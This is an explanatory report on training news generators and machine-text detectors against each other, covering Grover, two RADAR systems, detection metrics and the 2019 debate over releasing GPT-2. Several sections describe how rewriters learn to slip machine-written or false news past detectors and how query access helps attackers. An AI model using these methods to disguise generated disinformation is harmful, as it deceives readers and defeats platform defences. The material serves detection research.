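# Training a machine news generator and a machine-text detector against each other

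## The generator, the detector and what "stronger" means

Adversarial training of news generators and detectors is a machine-learning technique in which two models improve by working against each other. The generator writes or rewords news text. The detector classifies each article by origin (machine-written or human-written) or by accuracy (true or false). In a co-training loop, the two take turns: the generator learns from the detector's latest labels, and the detector learns from the generator's latest articles. The idea comes from the generative adversarial networks that Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014, which is why the older literature calls the detector a discriminator. Most researchers who build such loops for text want a better detector and treat the improved generator as a by-product.

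### From tokens to an article, from an article to a score

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the next one. After "The council voted to close the", a model might give "bridge" a probability of 0.30, "school" 0.15 and "banana" next to nothing. The program draws one token from this distribution, appends it and runs the model again on the longer text, until it draws a special token that marks the end. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, use this scheme for Grover, a model that writes a whole article from a headline. The probability of an article x with N tokens is the product of the single steps:

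p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(x_N | x₁, …, x_N₋₁)

A rewriter, which rewords existing machine text, follows the same rule, except that each probability also depends on that text. In ordinary training, developers adjust the model to make human text more probable under this formula. The formula doesn't account for whether the text is true or whether a detector would flag it.

The detector takes a finished article and estimates whether a human or a machine wrote it. In Grover's detector, Zellers and colleagues place a special token at the end of the article and take the model's internal state at that point, a long list of numbers that depends on all the preceding text. A final layer computes weighted sums of those numbers and turns them into probabilities for two labels, Human and Machine. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which for one article is −log p, where p is the probability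 the detector gave to the correct label. The loss is 0.11 when p is 0.9 and 2.30 when p is 0.1, so confident mistakes have the most influence on the next update. Other detectors need no such training and compute a statistic from the token probabilities of an existing language model.

The last step in detection is turning a score into a verdict. *RAID* (Dugan, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of more than six million machine-generated texts, describes how someone picks a threshold and the detector flags every article that scores at or above it. The choice of threshold matters a good deal, as the measures below show.

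### One turn of the loop

*RADAR* (Hu, Chen and Ho, 2023) pairs a rewriter with a detector of machine-written text. Before training, a fixed language model continues the openings of human-written documents to produce a machine-written counterpart for each. Each training pass then has two steps. In the first, the rewriter rewords a batch of the machine texts, and the detector, which is kept unchanged during this step, scores each rewording between 0 and 1 for how likely it is that a person wrote it. This score is the rewriter's reward, so its update makes high-scoring rewordings more probable. In the second step, the detector is updated on human texts, the original machine texts and the new rewordings, all correctly labelled. Hu and colleagues repeat the pass until the detector stops improving on held-out documents.

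Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) similarly alternate between training a generator and a detector, here for false news. Their paper, *RADAR*, shares its name with the first but is unrelated to it, so this report calls the two systems RADAR-2023 and RADAR-2026. In each of five rounds, the RADAR-2026 generator turns real articles into 500 false ones, the detector trains on those and 500 real articles, and the generator then adapts to the fakes the detector missed.

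Static training, in which the detector learns from a generator that never changes, provides a control for testing whether the alternation itself helps. In one of their controls, Ma and colleagues kept the five rounds and the 500 fakes per round and switched off only the generator's adaptation, so a gap between the detectors trained with and without adaptation cannot come from the quantity of data. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Iron Sharpens Iron*, give a reason to expect a gap. An adversary that improves alongside the detector produces easy examples first and hard ones later, a kind of curriculum, whereas a static set has the same difficulty throughout.

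### Who wrote it, and is it true?

The two RADARs answer different questions. Authorship detection asks whether a machine or a person wrote a text, whatever its truth. Falsehood detection asks whether a news text is true or false, whoever wrote it. Suppose that a town council really did vote to close an old bridge for repairs. Four invented articles cover the combinations:

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
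| Human | A reporter at the meeting writes that the council voted to close the bridge. | A hoaxer writes that the bridge collapsed and killed four people. |
| Machine | A language model turns the council's minutes into an accurate report. | A language model writes that the mayor secretly sold the bridge. |

An authorship detector should flag the bottom row, and a falsehood detector should flag the right-hand column. The two should give the same answer for the reporter's story and the tale of the mayor, but different answers for the other two. That difference would matter to a newspaper that uses a language model to write up council minutes.

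Much of the literature has confused authorship with falsehood. Grover's "fake news" detector labels articles Human or Machine, so its accuracy measures how well it identifies authorship. Su, Cardie and Nakov (2023), in *Adapting Fake News Detection to the Era of Large Language Models*, built a dataset of true and false articles written by humans and machines, and found that falsehood detectors often use authorship as a shortcut. In one set of runs, half of the true training articles were human-written and half machine-written. When all the false training articles were human-written, the detector caught 80% of human-written fakes but 20% of machine-written ones. When they were all machine-written, it caught 26% of human-written fakes. *Detection of Human and Machine-Authored Fake News in Urdu*, a 2024 paper on the same four classes, found that single four-way classifiers did worse on machine-written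 articles, true and false, than on human-written ones, so it trained separate classifiers for authorship and truth.

A detector that can recognize machine-written text may still be poor at recognizing false text. In *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) had Grover add one sentence to a news article in answer to a question. After training on examples of this kind, Grover's detector told the machine's sentences from human ones with 83% accuracy. Its accuracy was 71% at telling the machine's false sentences from its true ones, partly because the false answers tended to be longer, and it fell to 62% on short false answers. On human-written articles in which a few statements had been made false, it scored 53%, close to guessing. Schuster and colleagues attribute this to style, since people tend to write differently when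 they deceive, while a language model produces the same kind of prose for true and false claims. A volunteer who saw only the articles did slightly worse than the detector, with an F1 score (a combined measure of hits and false alarms, at best 1) of 0.68, and another who could look things up reached 0.84. With only two people and about a hundred examples, the size of the gap is uncertain, but it makes sense that outside information would help, because whether a claim is true depends on facts outside the text.

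### How to score a detector

An example with six hypothetical articles defines most of the measures. A detector gives three machine-written articles suspicion scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three human-written articles scores of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. With a threshold of 0.5, it flags two of the three machine-written articles, a true positive rate of 67%, and one of the three human-written articles, a false positive rate of 33%. Its accuracy, the share of all articles it classifies correctly, is four in six. With a threshold of 0.8, it flags one machine-written article and no human-written ones. The true positive rate falls to 33% and the false positive rate to zero, but accuracy is still four in six. The same definitions apply to falsehood detection, with false articles in place of machine-written ones and true articles in place of human-written ones.

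AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen machine text gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen human text. The six articles form nine pairs of one machine text and one human text. The machine text scores higher in seven of them, so the AUROC is 7/9, or 0.78. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Some papers report AUROC as a percentage.

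Anyone who uses a detector has to choose a threshold, however, and a wrong accusation against a human writer is costly. Dugan and colleagues therefore set each detector's threshold so that it flags 5% of human texts, and only then count how many machine texts it catches. Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, are stricter and allow 1%. They set the threshold on half of their human documents, at the score that 99% of those documents stay below, and measure everything on the other half. In their comparison RADAR-2023's detector had the best AUROC of nine detectors, 0.874, but at 1% false positives it caught only 24% of machine texts. Binoculars, a detector that compares the predictions of two language models, had a slightly lower AUROC of 0.854 and caught 74%. AUROC gives credit for good ranking anywhere on the scale, including the middle, where no careful user would put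 a threshold. The two measures can even move in opposite directions: after a paraphrasing model had reworded the machine texts, Binoculars' AUROC rose to 0.935 while its catch at 1% fell to 68%. (What share of the flagged articles are really machine-written depends on yet another quantity, how common machine text is to begin with.)

Attack success rate, the measure for altered text, is the share of machine texts caught by a detector before alteration that it misses afterwards. If a detector caught 80 articles and misses 20 of them once a rewriter has reworded them, the rate is 25%. Li and colleagues report most of their results this way. The measure ignores human texts, so a detector that flagged every article, human or machine, would have a perfect attack success rate of zero. The rate therefore means little without a false positive rate. Ma and colleagues define a successful attack more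 loosely, as any false article that the detector rates as more likely real than fake, whether or not it caught an earlier version.

### Three meanings of "stronger"

When a paper reports that a loop made a model stronger, it may mean that the model does better against its current partner in the loop. It may mean that the model does better against outside opponents, that is, generators, attacks or detectors that took no part in the training. For a generator there is also the sense an editor would have in mind, that people rate its writing more highly. These can come apart completely. The numbers in this table are invented:

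| Round | Detector's accuracy against its current partner | Detector's accuracy against an outside generator |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 62% |
| 2 | 79% | 68% |
| 3 | 68% | 74% |
| 4 | 60% | 79% |

The right-hand column tests the detector against the same outside generator throughout, and by that measure the detector improved in every round. Its scores in the middle column fall because its partner generator also changes, and is harder to detect in round 4 than in round 1. In the idealised theory of such games, those scores end at 50%, which is pure chance. A plausible explanation for the detector's improvement is that the partner lost its most obvious patterns, which pushed the detector towards subtler signs that other generators share.

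A detector can also learn the quirks of one generator and score better and better against it without improving against other generators. Or the two models can cycle, each adapting to the other's latest changes and losing its ability to counter earlier ones. A score against the current partner can't distinguish these cases, because both models change between measurements.

Tests against fixed opponents can show whether a generator or detector has become stronger. *Skill Rating for Generative Models* (Olsson, Bhupatiraju and colleagues, 2018) used tournaments like those in competitive games. Within one training run, it matched generators and discriminators against past and future versions of each other, which gave a useful measure of progress. It also used a tournament to compare separately trained models. Text detectors are usually tested more simply, on a generator they did not train against.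 RADAR-2023's detector reached an average AUROC of 0.922 against the rewriter it had trained with and 0.857 against OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo, which was not involved in the training. The second figure is the better guide to how the detector would perform in use, though it comes from only one unfamiliar generator.

A generator can also be stronger in a third sense, that people rate its text more highly. Zellers and colleagues asked crowd workers how trustworthy articles seemed, on a scale up to 3. Articles from human-written propaganda sites averaged 2.19, and Grover's versions of them averaged 2.42. The workers were asked whether an article read as if it came from a trustworthy source, so the question tested style more than belief, and they still rated Grover's imitations of ordinary news below real news. Text that convinces people does not necessarily get past a detector. In *Automatic Detection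 of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled*, Ippolito, Duckworth and colleagues (2019) compared ways of drawing tokens from a model's probabilities. They found that improvements in these methods had mainly helped to fool human readers, while introducing statistical oddities that automatic detectors pick up easily. Neither RADAR paper tested with people whether its generated text was convincing. Hu and colleagues had GPT-3.5-Turbo rate their rewriters' output, and Ma and colleagues leave human evaluation of their fakes to future work.

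### What each side knows, and who moves last

Training in a loop gives the generator and the detector information that neither would have in a contest outside the laboratory. The generator gets a score for every draft. The detector gets as many labelled machine texts as the experimenter chooses to produce, all from the same generator it will face next.

The main question about the attacker is how much access they have to the detector. Li and colleagues assume that the attacker can submit texts and see the output, but cannot inspect the detector's weights or internal states, because most commercial detectors are closed. Queries take time and money, so fewer are better. The attacker may use any openly available model, and alters only machine text because there is no reason to disguise human writing. Dugan and colleagues assume a weaker attacker, who has a single query and no knowledge of the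 detector. Results from the two settings are not interchangeable, because a detector that withstands one blind attempt may still fail against an attacker who can keep trying.

The defender in Grover, which Zellers and colleagues call the verifier, has unlimited real news but few fakes from any particular adversary. A platform can train its detector on articles from an account it has blocked, but it has no such examples from a new account. Experiments by Schuster and colleagues show how much a few examples can help. On articles that a person had begun and a machine had continued, with a fifth of the text machine-written, Grover's detector scored 51% before it had seen examples from that attacker and 95% after training on some. *Fight Poison with Poison* (2026), which concerns detection with few labelled examples, notes that RADAR-2023 and Li and colleagues' loop were not designed for that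 setting.

The order of updates also matters. RADAR-2023 updates the rewriter first and the detector second in each pass, so a test between the two comes just after the detector's update. A detector in public use is in the opposite position, because it stays fixed between updates while anyone with query access can adapt to it. The defender can respond only after collecting and labelling some of the resulting articles, which people have already read by then.

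## Grover and the signals a detector finds in machine-written news

Zellers and colleagues built Grover in 2019, when fake news still came from human writers, to find out how convincing machine-written fake news would be and how well other programs could detect it. To their surprise, the best detector of Grover's articles was Grover itself. They attributed this to traces that generation leaves in a text. Any authorship detector can learn to use such traces, with or without co-training.

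### A generator built as a threat model

In computer security, threat modelling means working out what an attacker would want and could do before designing a defence. Zellers and colleagues set up two roles: an adversary, who wants articles that carry a chosen message and pass as real news, and a verifier, who wants to tell those articles from real ones. The adversary needs control over the text, because propaganda that strays from its message is of little use. OpenAI's GPT-2, a general-purpose language model announced that February, offered less control than the task required.

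Grover therefore treats an article as five fields and learns their joint probability:

p(domain, date, authors, headline, body)

The domain is the news site's address. Given some of the fields, the model can produce the others, such as a body to fit a headline and a date. But a language model works from left to right, so the known fields must come before the missing ones, and five fields can be ordered in 5! = 120 ways. To avoid training on all 120, Zellers and colleagues randomly split each training article's fields into two sets, put each set in a standard order, and trained the model to predict the first set and then the second. Each field is in one set or the other, so there are only 2⁵ = 32 arrangements. They also dropped some fields at random so that the model learned to write with part of the metadata missing.

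The team trained Grover on RealNews, a 120-gigabyte collection of news articles extracted from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. RealNews covers the 5,000 news sites that Google News indexed. The team used articles from December 2016 to March 2019 for training and articles from April 2019 for testing. Grover has the same architecture as GPT-2 and comes in three sizes: Base with 124 million parameters, Large with 355 million and Mega with 1.5 billion. Training Mega took two weeks and cost about $25,000.

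Perplexity, a standard measure of such a model, expresses how uncertain the model is about each next token. A perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Grover-Mega reached 8.7 on the bodies of the April articles when it had the metadata. Withholding the metadata raised the perplexity of the three models by 0.6 to 0.9. GPT-2 models of the two smaller sizes had perplexities more than 5 points higher than their Grover counterparts, possibly because much of GPT-2's training text was not news.

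The trustworthiness ratings described earlier came from a test of Grover-Mega on 100 articles from each of four groups: real news, human-written propaganda, and Grover's versions of both. Three crowd workers rated each article from 1 to 3 for style, content and trustworthiness. They rated Grover's propaganda as more trustworthy than the human originals, and the difference was statistically significant. Grover's propaganda also kept to the subject of its headlines. Workers rated the fit between headline and body at 2.64, only slightly below the 2.85 for the originals.

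Articles could get high ratings without being accurate. Given a Guardian headline about the awkward timing of a planned "festival of Britain", Grover wrote about a conference instead and made up quotations from politicians. The workers still gave the article full marks for style and content.

### How well Grover detects Grover

The detection experiments used 10,000 article bodies that Grover generated from April 2019 metadata and 10,000 human-written articles from the same month. Each detector was trained on 5,000 articles per class. Another 2,000 articles were used to choose settings, and 8,000 were used for the final test.

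In the unpaired version of the test, the detector had to label one article Human or Machine. In the paired version, it received a human and a machine article with the same metadata and had to give the machine article the higher suspicion score. The researchers compared Grover with GPT-2; FastText, a simple classifier that uses only short sequences of words; and BERT, a model that processes text in both directions at once. For each combination of generator and detector, they used the generator setting that had been hardest for that detector on the validation articles, so the results are closer to a worst case than to an average.

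Unpaired accuracy, where guessing would give 50%, was as follows:

| Detector (parameters) | Against Grover-Mega | Against Grover-Large | Against Grover-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grover-Mega (1.5 billion) | 92.0% | 98.5% | 99.8% |
| Grover-Large (355 million) | 80.8% | 91.2% | 98.4% |
| BERT-Large (340 million) | 73.1% | 75.9% | 97.5% |
| GPT-2 (355 million) | 70.1% | 78.0% | 90.3% |
| Grover-Base (124 million) | 70.1% | 80.0% | 89.2% |
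| BERT-Base (110 million) | 67.2% | 76.6% | 84.1% |
| GPT-2 (124 million) | 66.2% | 71.9% | 83.5% |
| FastText (11 million) | 63.8% | 65.6% | 69.7% |

These figures are from the conference version, and the 73% that the abstract gives for the best rival is BERT-Large's 73.1%. The results for detecting text generated by Grover-Mega differ slightly in a revised preprint, where Grover-Mega scores 91.6%, Grover-Large 79.5% and BERT-Large 68.0%. The best rival there is the larger GPT-2, at 70.1%, so the abstract's 73% no longer matches the table. Grover ranks above its rivals in both versions.

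Model size explains much of the variation in accuracy in the table. When the generator and detector are Grovers of the same size, accuracy is around 90%. It falls to 80.8% or lower when the generator is larger, and rises above 98% when the detector is larger. Size also affects the abstract's comparison of Grover-Mega, which has 1.5 billion parameters, with BERT-Large, which has 340 million. Grover-Mega is 19 points more accurate than BERT-Large, but 11 of those points are its lead over the smaller Grover-Large. The other 8, Grover-Large's lead over BERT-Large, are a better estimate of Grover's advantage apart from size.

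The paired test was easier. On articles written by Grover-Mega, Grover-Mega itself scored 97.4%, Grover-Large 89.0% and BERT-Large 84.1%. Zellers and colleagues infer that detectors have trouble with calibration, because they can often pick out the more suspect of two articles but their scores don't reliably fall on the correct side of a fixed threshold. The unpaired figures are the relevant ones outside the laboratory, where a detector has no matching human article for comparison.

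A verifier will rarely have 5,000 articles from the adversary it faces. The researchers therefore tested a detector trained on only a few articles from Grover-Mega, with text from a weaker Grover making up the rest of the 5,000 machine examples. When the weaker model was Grover-Large, accuracy was about 78% with between 16 and 256 Grover-Mega articles. Without the added text, it was about 50%, which is chance. Text from a related generator can therefore replace much of the missing training data. A co-training loop also trains its detector on text from related generators, the successive versions of its partner, but the weaker Grover in this experiment was fixed.

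### Why a relative of the generator detects it well

On the *Grover* project page (2019), the team attributes the result to a generator's familiarity with its own "habits, quirks, and traits". The paper offers two more precise possible explanations, which are connected because the usual remedy for one produces the other.

Exposure bias is a mismatch between how a language model is trained and how it generates text. In training, it predicts each token from the human-written tokens before it, but when it generates an article, it continues its own text. If it samples an odd token, the context becomes unlike any in its training, which may make the next token odder still. To look for exposure bias, Zellers and colleagues plotted Grover-Mega's perplexity at each position in an article. Text sampled from Grover's full distribution had higher perplexity than human text, and the gap widened as the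 article went on, as one would expect if the model were drifting further from human language.

Researchers disagree about how serious the drift is. *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (2019) measured the quality, diversity and consistency of generated text and found that the mismatch caused some loss, but it was limited and did not grow with the length of the preceding text. Language models trained in the ordinary way seem able to recover from a stretch of bad text. The two results come from different measures, so they do not contradict each other outright. But exposure bias remains a hypothesis for why Grover's text is detectable, and Zellers and colleagues also present it as one.

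Developers reduce the drift with truncated sampling, which prevents the generator from choosing very improbable tokens. Grover mainly uses a form of this called nucleus sampling. At each step, it ranks the tokens by probability, keeps the most probable ones until their probabilities add up to a threshold such as 96%, and discards the rest, known as the tail. After "The council voted to close the", it would keep "bridge" and "school" and discard "banana".

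The text becomes more sensible, but it now lacks the tail words that people sometimes use because the facts call for them, as when a council votes to close an ossuary. If the model's probabilities describe human writing correctly, each human token has a 96% chance of falling inside the threshold, and a human text of n tokens stays inside it with probability 0.96ⁿ. That probability is about 0.017 for 100 tokens and roughly one in 700 million for 500. Text from the truncated generator always stays inside. A detector that knew exactly where the tail began could therefore treat a single tail token as proof that this generator had not written the text. The generator would be about 60 times as likely as a person to produce a 100-token passage with no tail tokens.

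It is hard for a detector to tell where the tail begins because the generator's own probabilities define it. A detector can estimate the boundary well if its probabilities are similar to the generator's, but it will often misplace the boundary if it represents language differently. Zellers and colleagues think this could explain BERT's weaker results, and they note in support that detection was hardest at different levels of truncation for BERT-Large and Grover-Large. Real detectors still fall far short of the ideal calculation. The test articles were up to 1,024 tokens long, and at that length the missing tail should identify machine-written text almost every time, yet Grover-Mega scored only 92%.

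OpenAI's work on GPT-2 gives independent evidence that truncation leaves a strong signal, and that word counts alone can reveal much of it. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) tested a simple detector that uses only the frequencies of words and word pairs, with no model of the generator's probabilities. Against the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2, it scored 74% when the model sampled from its full distribution and 93% when the model sampled only from its most probable tokens.

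The same team also trained larger detectors on text from one sampling method and tested them on text from another. A detector trained on text restricted to a short list of probable tokens scored 99.1% on more text of that kind but 50.2% on unrestricted text from the same GPT-2, so it had evidently learned to recognize only the restriction. A detector trained on nucleus-sampled text scored 96.0% on its own kind, 94.4% on unrestricted text and 96.4% on the short-list kind. Near-perfect accuracy under training conditions can therefore come from an artifact that disappears when the generator's operator changes one setting.

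Solaiman and colleagues report that detection accuracy rose with the length of the text and passed 90% at about 100 tokens, or some 70 English words. A comment under a news story is often shorter than that.

The best detector in their study, however, contradicts part of the Grover result. It was RoBERTa, a relative of BERT that does not generate text in the usual way and shares neither architecture nor token vocabulary with GPT-2. With 356 million parameters, it identified text from the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 with about 95% accuracy, and it consistently did better than a GPT-2 detector of equal capacity. Solaiman and colleagues point out that a model built only to classify can look at the words on both sides of a given word, which helps with detection but hinders writing.

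Grover's lead over BERT may partly reflect its knowledge of news rather than its similarity to the generator. Zellers and colleagues gave BERT extra training on RealNews, with 50,000 updates of 256 text sequences each. The Grover-Mega checkpoint used as a detector had gone through 700,000 updates of 512 sequences each, about 28 times as many sequences in total. Similarity to the generator probably does help, particularly where truncation is the main clue, but RoBERTa's result shows that a detector can work without it.

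### Grover was not a co-training loop

Grover's generator and detector never trained against each other. The generator learned only to predict the text of RealNews, over 800,000 updates, and never received the detector's scores. The detector started from a copy of the model saved after 700,000 updates in the same run. The researchers chose this earlier copy to limit the overlap between the two sets of parameters and to come closer to real conditions. The detector then trained on a fixed collection of human and machine articles. This is static training in the terms introduced earlier, except that the researchers chose the hardest sampling setting for each detector, which did not change the generator's weights.

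The misunderstanding is easy to explain, because the paper casts its adversary and verifier as opponents and refers to an "arms race between generators and discriminators". The phrase introduces a discussion of what happens when one side has the larger model, but some later accounts take it literally. In *DeepTrust*, a thesis on checking financial information from Twitter, Chan (2022) describes "an escalating competition between two participants" that eventually yields a strong generator and a strong verifier. Chan also calls the generator the detector's "paired adversarial model" and says the verifier improves over iterations. The original experiments involved no such escalating competition or repeated improvement, and "paired" there means only that the detector sees two articles side by side.

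Given this correction, Grover's 92% shows how well a detector can do against a generator that doesn't adapt, but not whether alternating the training improves either model. Evidence for that has to come from loops that researchers actually ran, such as RADAR-2023 and RADAR-2026. Zellers and colleagues considered a step in this direction called adversarial filtering, which generates more text than necessary and keeps a selected part, but they found that it didn't work well for long articles.

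### Whether to release a generator

If a generator is its own best detector, withholding it also withholds the best defence against it. Zellers and colleagues drew this conclusion in the Grover paper, and Rowan Zellers made the case at greater length in *Why We Released Grover*, a 2019 essay in The Gradient. He argued that Grover's articles were not yet good enough to do much damage, because they were long enough for detectors to find mistakes and an adversary would still need a lot of human labour to direct the model. In his view, withholding the weights would hardly stop a serious adversary, who could train a larger model for a modest sum, but defenders needed the weights to study attacks and to turn the model into a detector. He thought limited access through a website would either fail to prevent misuse or get in the way of research.

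OpenAI had been more cautious with GPT-2, releasing it in four sizes over nine months in 2019: 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November. Solaiman and colleagues explain that larger models tend to write more coherently and so carry a greater risk of misuse, and that the intervals let OpenAI use what it had learned from one size when deciding about the next. The delay also gave other researchers time to prepare and the public time to become more sceptical. In response to the Grover argument, they accept that release has benefits for defence, but say that it also enables misuse and that the defences are not impenetrable.

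Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, had defended the decision to withhold the full model in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*. He worried mainly about short comments rather than long fake articles. He argued that a model that could produce endless varied comments supporting any cause would let a small group simulate public agreement, and that the comments would be practically undetectable. He expected someone to reproduce the model within a few months anyway, but thought the delay would give lawmakers a chance to respond.

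The two camps acted more alike than their arguments suggested. The Grover team published the two smaller models and at first gave Mega only to researchers who applied, more than 30 teams by the time of Zellers's essay. Zellers credited OpenAI's experiment as part of the inspiration, and he was unhappy that his team had drawn up the rules for applicants on its own. In MIT Technology Review, Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, which was involved in Grover, applauded OpenAI's gradual process but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". In September 2019 the Grover team let anyone download Mega, reasoning that other large models were public by then.

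The prediction about replication came true before OpenAI had published its own version. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues describe how two master's students with no experience in language modelling reproduced the withheld 1.5-billion-parameter model at an estimated computing cost of $50,000. The students started from Grover's published code and kept most of its settings. One reason they gave for publishing their copy was the Grover paper's claim that large generators are the best tool against generated text. When OpenAI released its model in November, Solaiman and colleagues accepted that secrecy was no longer workable, because motivated people could reproduce the results without OpenAI's help.

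The claim that defenders need the weights has held up less well. In May 2019 OpenAI published texts from all four sizes of GPT-2, including the two it was still withholding, so that others could train detectors on them. RoBERTa later detected GPT-2's output better than GPT-2 itself did, so a good detector can evidently be trained on samples of a generator's output without the generator. But an adversary can train a public model further on text of its own choosing, and defenders without the weights cannot easily produce examples of the resulting output.

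Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, who had access to GPT-2 as OpenAI's partners, found that such further training made Grover much worse at recognising the model's text. Grover still flagged a small share of that text, and it flagged almost no human text. Flags on even one or two per cent of an account's posts are reasonable grounds for suspecting the account, but they don't show which of its other posts are machine-written.

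Neither camp could claim that detection had solved the problem. OpenAI considered its detector's 95% accuracy too low for use on its own and recommended combining it with human judgement, public education and metadata, such as how many accounts share an internet address. For example, if 1 article in 100 is machine-written and the detector is right about 95% of each class, then out of 10,000 articles it flags 95 of the 100 machine-written ones and 495 of the 9,900 human ones. About five of every six flagged articles are therefore human-written. OpenAI also acknowledged that publishing the detector helped adversaries, who could check their text against it.

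OpenAI reported in November 2019 that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. This is equally consistent with Zellers's view that the danger was limited and with the view that nine months of caution had helped. It is weak evidence for either, since Solaiman and colleagues monitored public forums and acknowledge that the best-resourced groups, such as those working for governments, are hard to observe.

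Researchers continued to discuss staged release after the debate about GPT-2 ended. OpenAI had hoped that staged release and sharing models among partners would become "a key foundation of responsible publication in AI". *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) recommends outside audits during a staged release. It also suggests that a neutral board decide who gets early access, so that auditors can publish unflattering results without fear of losing their access. Such a board would also address Zellers's complaint about one team making up the rules alone. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) lists staged release among the methods that some experts still recommend, but gives an example of how easily it can fail. Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service before publishing the weights in 2022, but the weights leaked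 12 days after the service opened.

Cost is no longer a barrier to training a model of GPT-2's ability. *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100* estimates that training the original in 2019 cost about $43,000. Seven years later, about a thousand lines of code and a single machine with eight graphics processors were enough to surpass GPT-2 for less than $100.

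## Why the two-player game can improve both sides

Grover's detector learned from a generator that never changed. In *Generative Adversarial Nets*, Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) analysed the case in which both models learn. They compared the generator to a team of counterfeiters and the detector to the police, and argued that competition improves both until the police can no longer tell counterfeit banknotes from real ones. They showed mathematically why the generator should improve, but whether the detector also improves depends on assumptions that their mathematics leaves out.

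Suppose every news article is either type A, which ends with a summary, or type B, which does not, and a detector can detect only an article's type. Human writers produce A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. The generator produces A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2, so it writes too many summaries.

### The objective and the best detector

Let D(x) be the detector's estimate of the probability that a person wrote article x. Goodfellow and colleagues define the value of the game as

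V(D, G) = E_human[log D(x)] + E_generator[log(1 − D(x))]

The first term averages over human articles and the second over the generator's. V is at most zero, and it equals zero only if the detector scores every human article 1 and every machine article 0. With equal numbers of each, V is −2 times the cross-entropy loss defined earlier. Training the detector raises V and training the generator lowers it, so the game is the minimax problem min_G max_D V(D, G).

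To find the best detector, hold the generator fixed. Each possible article x contributes p_human(x) log D(x) + p_generator(x) log(1 − D(x)) to V. An ideal detector can choose its score for each article separately, so it can maximise each contribution on its own. Setting the derivative with respect to D(x) to zero gives

D*(x) = p_human(x) / (p_human(x) + p_generator(x))

*The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) explains that the score depends only on how probable this one article is under each of the two distributions. In the toy case, D* is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.8) = 0.43 on A and 0.4/(0.4 + 0.2) = 0.67 on B. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector labels every A machine-written and every B human-written. It correctly classifies 80% of the machine's articles and 40% of the human ones, for an overall accuracy of 60%, which is the highest any rule can achieve.

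### What the generator minimises

Putting D* back into V shows what the generator is up against. Let m be the even mixture of the two distributions, so that D* = p_human/2m and 1 − D* = p_generator/2m. Each of the two terms in V then contains a −log 2, and what remains is a pair of Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergences. The KL divergence of p from q is the average of log(p/q) over samples from p, and it is zero only when the two distributions are equal. The result is

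max_D V = −log 4 + 2 · JSD(p_human, p_generator)

where JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is the average of the two distributions' KL divergences from their mixture. It is also zero only when they are equal. Against an ideal detector, the generator can therefore reach the minimum, −log 4 or about −1.386, only by reproducing the human distribution exactly. D* is then 0.5 on every article and the detector can only guess. This is the equilibrium of the game.

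The table follows the toy generator there in two steps:

| Generator's share of A and B | D* on A | D* on B | Best V | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.43 | 0.67 | −1.338 | 60% |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.46 | 0.57 | −1.375 | 55% |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | −1.386 | 50% |

Goodfellow and colleagues prove that alternating updates lead to this point under strong conditions. The detector must reach its optimum after each change to the generator, and the generator must change in small steps and adjust the probabilities of texts directly. A real generator adjusts the weights of a neural network instead, so the proof doesn't cover it.

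Small steps matter even in the toy case. Against a frozen detector that scores A at 0.43 and B at 0.67, the generator does best by writing only B, which cuts the detector's accuracy to 20%. But human writers produce B only 40% of the time, so this moves the generator further from them than when it started, and an updated detector would reach 80%. Repeated overshooting like this is one way training loops can cycle without settling, which a later section covers. *Deep Latent-Variable Models for Text Generation* (2022) points out a related problem: when the detector is imperfect, the generator reduces only a lower bound on the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It can then lower V by exploiting the detector's mistakes without coming any closer to human writing.

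### One side's gain is the other's loss

Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) describes this version of the game as zero-sum, meaning that the generator's loss is the negative of the detector's. No update can improve both scores at once, so saying that training "strengthens both" models can only mean that each gets better against opponents outside the game.

The theory supports such a gain for the generator. When the toy generator moves from 0.8 to 0.7, the best accuracy any detector can reach falls from 60% to 55%, even for detectors that had no part in the loop. This requires only that the generator has really moved towards human writing.

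The theory gives no such guarantee for the detector. In the toy case, its rule that A means machine was the best one before the move and is still the best one after it. The detector has only learned to be less confident. How well the rule works on an outside generator depends on whether that generator also writes A more often than people do. The rule scores 65% against a generator that writes A 90% of the time, but a worse-than-chance 45% against one that writes A 50% of the time, which is less often than people do.

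If the generator fully succeeded, the detector would do even worse. At equilibrium, the ideal detector scores every article 0.5, including articles from the original generator, which an earlier version of the detector could classify with 60% accuracy. Olsson and colleagues observed something similar when they trained a generator to imitate a simple bell-shaped distribution. The generator mastered the task by about iteration 8,000, after which the discriminators no longer gave useful judgments. But discriminators that had trained against ten past opponents as well as the current one could still judge the earlier generators' samples. RADAR-2023's detector gets some of the same protection because it keeps training on the original machine texts alongside the new rewordings.

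The detector can therefore improve only before equilibrium, or from examples kept from that period. It also needs room to improve, which the toy detector lacks because it is already perfect for its task. Real detectors such as Grover-Mega fall well short of the ideal. A training loop can't raise the limit on how well a detector can do against a given outside generator, but it may bring the detector closer to that limit.

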